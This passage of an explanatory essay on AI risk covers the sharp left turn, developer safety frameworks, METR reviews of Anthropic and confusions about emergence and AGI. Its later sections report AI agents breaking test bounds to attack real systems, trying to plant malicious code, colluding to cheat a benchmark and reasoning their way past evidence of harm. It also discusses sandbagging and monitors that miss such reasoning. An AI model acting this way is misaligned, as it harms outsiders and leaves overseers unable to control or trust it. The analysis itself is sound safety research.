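Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made a stronger claim in a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, so that it can master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He also expects that the methods that kept weaker systems well behaved will then stop working.

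The argument depends on the claim that experience corrects a system's bad reasoning but not aims that differ slightly from what people want. A system that reasons badly about physics, for example, makes predictions that turn out to be wrong. Good reasoning habits also help in many fields, so getting better at one tends to help with others. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and the intelligence it produced also turned out to work for mathematics and space travel. The goal of leaving more descendants did not carry over in the same way, since people use contraception.

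Later that year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, broke the argument into separate claims. Three of these claims are that abilities will generalise to many domains, perhaps in a sudden transition, that alignment techniques which worked before the transition will fail during it, and that people will be unable to intervene. Separating the claims shows how much the argument depends on suddenness. If abilities spread gradually, the techniques might fail anyway, but people would see early failures in systems they could still correct.

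In 2023, Quintin Pope objected to the analogy between human evolution and AI training. Evolution shapes genes, and for most of history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Human abilities took off when people began to use culture to pass on what they had learned. Pope argues that the jump came from removing this bottleneck, and that AI training has no comparable one, because it adjusts the network's knowledge directly and already draws on most of what people have written. A defender of Soares could answer that AI systems may still remove a different bottleneck, for instance by taking over AI research.

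Another objection denies the asymmetry. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment may well generalise further than capability, because recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing one about. A language model learns a lot about human values from its training text long before it can run a company. This shows that a capable model will probably know what people want, but Soares never doubted that and worried instead about whether the model would care.

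The experimental evidence is mixed. When Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained beneficial traits, the improvement spread to subjects outside the training, which is some evidence against the claim that only abilities generalise. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on, which is a small example of abilities improving without a matching improvement in aims. But that shift took place over a training run, and nobody has observed the sudden, general version that Soares described. Abrupt changes in small networks make that version a little more plausible, although they concern single skills such as copying digits, and a simultaneous jump across many fields would need some common cause.

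### What companies and regulators measure

Developers' current frameworks grew out of the left-hand column of the table. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had until then come into force mainly for misuse by people. All the main frameworks have since come to cover a model's own behaviour to some extent, but most of their thresholds still depend on capability.

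Anthropic's current policy, version 3.3 (May 2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. The research threshold concerns AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The rewritten policy relies more on published safety goals and on risk reports that cover all its deployed models. Anthropic makes its argument about propensity in those reports, where it has to persuade readers rather than pass a test.

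Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. The Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI classes long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and undermining safeguards separately as "research categories", which it studies without setting such thresholds.

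Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The highest level for research applies to a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI. For misalignment, the company asks whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control if nobody added protections. This is also a test of what a model could do, so the company can act without first determining the model's goals, but it may restrict a well-behaved model as a result.

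The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) draws the distinction most fully. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the models that pose the greatest risks. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools and the amount of human oversight) as separate sources of risk. The capabilities include autonomy and long-horizon planning, and the propensities include power-seeking and resistance to goal changes.

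| | Capability | Autonomy | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for weapons and AI research | Part of the case on AI research and misalignment | A written argument in risk reports |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in three areas | Research category | Research categories |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels in several areas | Part of the level for automated research | No threshold; ability to undermine control stands in for it |
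| EU code | Basis of every risk tier | Listed as a capability | Separate source of risk; may enter the tiers |

Even under the code, developers have to define their tiers by capability and may add propensity. They also have to include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for abilities that improve after testing. The preference for capability is understandable, because a tester can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once, but has no equally simple way to show that it would never choose to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

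*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios where they acted as autonomous agents. Such results show that models have harmful tendencies under some conditions, but they provide little evidence of how common those conditions are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the scenarios.

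### Arguments from inability

Developers have relied for years on the argument that a model's intentions don't matter if it can't do something dangerous. METR's reviews of Anthropic during 2026 show that this argument is getting harder to make.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's support for it, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR was persuaded by other evidence that the model was incapable of such work, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

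By June, METR's tests no longer settled the matter. METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR still thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. That conclusion rests on a judgement about the quality of the model's work, which is much easier to dispute than a failed test.

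In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

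A simple calculation shows what happens when the argument from inability gives way. Suppose that

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

If the chance that the model is able is 1% and the other two factors are 10% and 50% (all invented values), the risk is their product, 0.05%. If only the chance that the model is able rises, to 90%, the risk becomes 4.5%, which is 90 times higher. To return to the original risk, the developer would have to make the product of the other two factors 90 times smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence weakest for those two factors.

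The argument also assumes that the model tries its best on tests. A model that deliberately did badly would look safe because it hid its abilities, and the abilities it would need to do this are among those that grow. Anthropic therefore begins its case in the August report by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is wrong, failed tests are no longer good evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence about its propensities becomes unreliable too, because both come from observing a model that may know it is being tested.

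### Automating one field

A model could speed up AI research without being general or having goals of its own. This would affect every other risk, because developers would have less calendar time between one level of capability and the next to run tests and build protections.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether this is happening. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5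 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other laboratories lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, with some informal estimates as high as a factor of 12. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

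People were still directing the work behind this acceleration, and the systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own. By Carlsmith's standards, they showed strong capability in one field, limited autonomy and no sign of strategic aims, yet this may be close to the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for more protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that one indicator in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation.

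Probably no one could measure such a threshold precisely. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, on a simple reading AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic's threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared the current pace with a later period that may already have been faster. And doubling the rate of progress "in capabilities" has a definite meaning only on a scale with equal steps, which Lewis argues nobody has. A company can still treat such a threshold as a reason to investigate further, but it is too imprecise to be the only basis for deciding whether to stop.

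### Capable systems without agency

If loss of control requires several properties together, developers could try to build systems that lack some of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would have no goals that persist from one question to the next.

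They also want to use it as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over all the theories that fit the data:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

The guardrail would block an action if the weighted average of the theories' estimated chances of harm exceeded a limit. Suppose that one theory has 95% of the weight and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival with 5% of the weight implies 30%. The average is about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the leading theory's estimate is below that limit.

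The proposal changes almost nothing in the left-hand column of the earlier table. A system that answers biology questions extremely well is as useful as an agent to a person planning an attack, and perhaps more so, unless someone restricts its answers. A developer can also easily turn it into an agent by putting it in a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the action that would best achieve a user's goal and then carries out that action. If it worked, Bengio and colleagues' design would at least remove hidden aims in the model itself. That would be a real gain, because safeguards, the third factor in the risk calculation, are easier to inspect than the second factor.

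Whether it would work is an open technical question. Nobody can average over every theory of the world, so a trained network would have to approximate the calculation, and its developers would need some assurance that it had learned nothing else. Forecasts may also cause what they predict, such as a bank failure, so training that rewards accuracy could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as if nobody would act on its predictions.

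Gwern's commercial objection to tool AI applies here too, because companies will not replace the agents they now pay for with a safer system that can't do the work. The objection is weakest against the proposal's guardrail, which a company could add to the agents it already sells. The guardrail would have to foresee consequences at least as well as those agents do, and be fast enough to check every action that matters.

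## Common confusions in public and expert debate

A "Scientist AI" makes sense only if intelligence and agency can be separated, but people often conflate the two in public statements about AI. In five well-documented cases between 2023 and 2026, people had real evidence about one property of AI systems, but they or their audiences used it to draw conclusions about a different property.

### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

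In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". Its example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to prompts in Bengali, a language supposedly absent from its training. A Google executive added that the system could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting.

Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that the training data did include Bengali. Google's paper on PaLM, the model in question, lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training text. The full text was 780 billion tokens, so the Bengali share was about 200 million tokens. Even if a Bengali word takes four tokens, that is 50 million words, or roughly 500 novels.

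Google answered that PaLM had practised only completing sentences in Bengali and other languages, and that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions across languages. This claim is defensible, and learning to translate from text that mostly isn't arranged as translations is impressive. But it is a much smaller claim than saying that PaLM learned Bengali from no examples. That would be close to impossible, because nothing in English text determines the Bengali word for "river".

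The evidence concerned an ability that nobody had explicitly trained, which is the loosest sense of "emergent". The television programme didn't compare PaLM with a smaller model, so it didn't show a jump in ability. Researchers could test how much the Bengali text mattered by retraining the same model without any of it, but this would be expensive.

"Teaching themselves" also suggests initiative, as if the program had decided to learn something. CSET points out that initiative was never part of any scientific definition of emergence. PaLM's parameters changed only during a training run that Google's engineers designed and started, and a prompt in Bengali doesn't change them. The case does show that a developer may not know what a model can do, because a model can learn something from a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset.

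### The committee that called emergence "debunked"

Leaders of the US House Science Committee exaggerated in the opposite direction. In December 2023 they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was then setting up an AI safety institute, to raise concerns about the quality of AI safety research. One of their examples was the work on emergent abilities, which they described as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". They were referring to the Stanford paper on scoring by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

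"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" weakened the evidence for sudden jumps in ability as models grow, but calling emergent abilities "debunked" suggests that the abilities themselves were an error. The Stanford paper did not dispute that the largest GPT-3 model could add three-digit numbers and that the smallest could not do so reliably. It questioned whether performance rose suddenly between those sizes, and it left open the possibility of real jumps in language models.

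The committee's wording also left out predictability, the part of the debate that matters most to a government. CSET notes that the smooth scores came after the jumps, so they did not settle whether such jumps could be forecast. In 2023, a legislator could reasonably have concluded that the evidence for sudden jumps was weaker than claimed and that the agency should fund better forecasting, but nobody had the evidence to justify dropping the subject.

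### OpenAI's president and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and reporters immediately disagreed about whether the company had announced artificial general intelligence (AGI). Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that, according to OpenAI, the model likely marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company wasn't officially calling it AGI. Three days later, a summary of press reports by Kagi News (2026) said OpenAI had declared that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold.

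Most of the disagreement disappears once OpenAI's position is distinguished from that of its president, Greg Brockman, who briefed reporters before the launch. Brockman told them "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology site. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

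Brockman stated a personal belief and did not make it the company's formal position when a reporter gave him the chance. Franzen's version may reflect another of Brockman's remarks, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports more fully. In that remark, he imagined people looking back in a couple of years and dating the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

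The reports also used different definitions for the claim. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen used OpenAI's charter definition, which is about autonomy and paid work. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other.

The best evidence for Brockman's view came from the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had based its human baseline on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle experience or ability, and had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even when they won. At maximum effort, and in the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could also work directly inside ordinary software, on tasks that Fried (2026) lists in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, including laying out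 a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as learning new things quickly and using them has a fair case that Astra qualified.

The case against calling Astra AGI is that games and demonstrations cover too little. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that the model was a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that the key unknown was how robust its new skills were, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks. Live Science also reported a complaint that Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of prompts. This complaint does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the large difference between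 the two official setups came from what the model could remember.

The claim had hardly been tested against OpenAI's own charter. The company's closest thing to a test of economically valuable work is GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from paid occupations. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Two months later, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. That is one employer's judgement, but it concerns the relevant property, the ability to do economically valuable work.

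Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, offers the most charitable reading of Brockman's remark by treating it as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most of the features phones have now, but it still began the smartphone era. Brockman may turn out to be right on this reading, but nobody can check the claim today, so it is little use for deciding how to handle the model.

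OpenAI's decisions about Astra depended on the model's cyber abilities, and would have made equal sense without any mention of AGI. OpenAI's testers concluded that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, which put it at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

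### Agents that reached outside their tests

Other news that summer made the word "AGI" sound more ominous. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, each disclosed that agents had gained access to, or tried to attack, real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) ran in *Scientific American* under a headline about agents going "rogue" again.

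"Rogue" can mean that a system went beyond the bounds its operators intended, as these agents did. It can also mean that the system had acquired purposes of its own. Experts whom Reuters consulted rejected that second reading, according to Kagi News. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the danger lies in autonomous systems that pursue assigned goals in unexpected ways.

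The circumstances of the tests support her. In the UK case, the agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The models had not been told to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. The institute found no real-world harm.

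*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents that had a different cause. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. An agent that trusts such a statement may mistake a real company for part of the exercise, although it should also notice signs that the statement is wrong.

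The phrase "assigned goals" does not fit the OpenAI incident neatly. Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate it, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them cooperated in attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes her account. The agents had also worked out a general method of cheating on the benchmark they were taking. They were pursuing the score, while the testers wanted to know whether they could solve the problems. The score was still a goal that came from the test, but pursuing it this way is closer to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 than to obedience.

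People may find it hard to distinguish an AI that chooses only its means from one that also chooses its goal. Carro and Lagnado asked participants about a fictional AI that hacked bank accounts. When a user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the rating was 74. It was about the same, at 73, when the AI had also chosen the goal after deciding that wealth would increase its influence. Choosing the means seems to be enough to raise blame. But the distinction matters a great deal for predicting what a system will do next, because an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to continue once the task is gone.

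### What the UK institute found on replaying its case

At first nobody could tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting on real people. During the original run it had referred to them as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much that belief mattered. On long tasks, an agent's scaffold periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers at the institute took the summary from just before the attack and edited it:

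1. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real.
2. They let the model resume its task, with another program inventing the replies to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.
3. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether continuing would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

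After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 insertions. When the researchers added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition was therefore much more effective than evidence of harm, but the failure rate was still too high to consider the model reliably controlled.

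Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the work continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

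This is good evidence that the attack didn't depend on an honest mistake about who was real, but weaker evidence about the motive. The researchers had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence on causes as relatively indirect. They also varied what the model knew about its target but didn't vary the task. A more direct test would be to withdraw the task partway through, or supply the answer, and see whether the attack stopped. If it did, the assigned-goal reading would be much stronger.

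In a second experiment with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The low figures are hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that the test concerned their conduct, and may have behaved better only for that reason. Astra, by contrast, may have been less careful than it would be in the real world, because in 89% of runs it concluded that the replies to its actions were fabricated.

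### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* used "emergent" in yet another sense, to describe bad behavior that appeared outside the task a model was fine-tuned on. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

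In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but with requests that openly asked for it for a computer security class. That copy stayed well behaved, so the code alone wasn't responsible for the effect. A plausible explanation is that the first set of examples taught the model the general character of an assistant willing to harm the people it works for, and the model showed the same character elsewhere.

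"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al.) uses "emergent" to mean that a broad change followed unexpectedly from narrow training. The paper doesn't claim that misalignment appears once a model passes a certain size, and later researchers reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In the main experiment, the model answered questions and did not act autonomously.

Someone who knows only the other sense of the word could easily confuse the two and expect a large model to turn hostile at some point as it grows. The experiment doesn't support that expectation. It does support the worry that a company fine-tuning a model on a narrow and slightly dubious task may change the model's behavior in situations the company never thinks to test. The same mechanism can also spread good behavior, as in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits.

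### Gradual progress and borrowed goals can still be dangerous

A capability can become dangerous without a sudden jump. If a model's success rate on a harmful task starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points with each new version, the ninth successor succeeds 90% of the time. It is as dangerous as a model that reached 90% in a single version. People who recognize that a claim about a sudden jump is exaggerated are sometimes tempted to conclude that there is nothing to worry about, but gradual progress can lead to the same risk.

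Gradual change can also surprise people. CSET describes forecasting contests, run by Jacob Steinhardt with real money at stake, in which forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their next set of forecasts was much more accurate. Low expectations are enough to explain the first surprise, even if the models improved without a discontinuity.

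How much warning people get also depends on how long it takes to measure the capability they are worried about. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had teams spend hundreds of hours planning fictional biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models of the time didn't seem to help. But according to CSET, such trials weren't completed until almost a year after GPT-4's release. At today's rate of development, a company can release several new models in that time. Smooth progress on another test can provide warning in the meantime only if researchers know how its scores relate to the capability in question.

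The matching mistake about agents is to infer that an incident was only a software bug because the agent has "no will of its own". Techdirt avoids it, objecting to the word "rogue" but treating the incidents as serious. An agent that ignores limits to finish its work can do so on any job, including a harmless one, and a company may assign thousands of jobs a day. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack in the Järviniemi scenarios, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle rather than the harm. A more capable model, or one with better access, would face fewer such obstacles.

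Motivated reasoning also makes such conduct harder to catch. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning looks for signs of bad intent, but an agent that has persuaded itself that its target is fictional may show none. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in one of the company's own incidents.

### Four questions to ask about a claim

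Suppose a headline announces that a bank's AI has suddenly taught itself to deceive regulators. A reader could ask:

1. **Which property does the evidence concern?** One misleading report is evidence about what the model did in one situation. It doesn't show that the model is generally intelligent, that it can work for weeks without help, or that it wants anything.
2. **Compared with what?** "Suddenly" needs earlier models that took the same test, with the same scoring and the same scaffold, and failed. "Taught itself" needs someone to have checked the training data for examples of misleading reports.
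3. **Who set the goal, and who chose the means?** If the bank told the model to minimise fines, the goal was the bank's and the deception may have been the model's. If the bank also asked for the deception, this is a story about the bank. If the model kept deceiving regulators after the bank had withdrawn the task, it would be a much more alarming one.
4. **What harm remains possible if the dramatic part is false?** The model may have improved gradually and may have no aims beyond its instructions. False reports can still reach the regulator, and how many do depends on what the model is able to write, which systems it can use, and whether anyone reads the reports before they go out.
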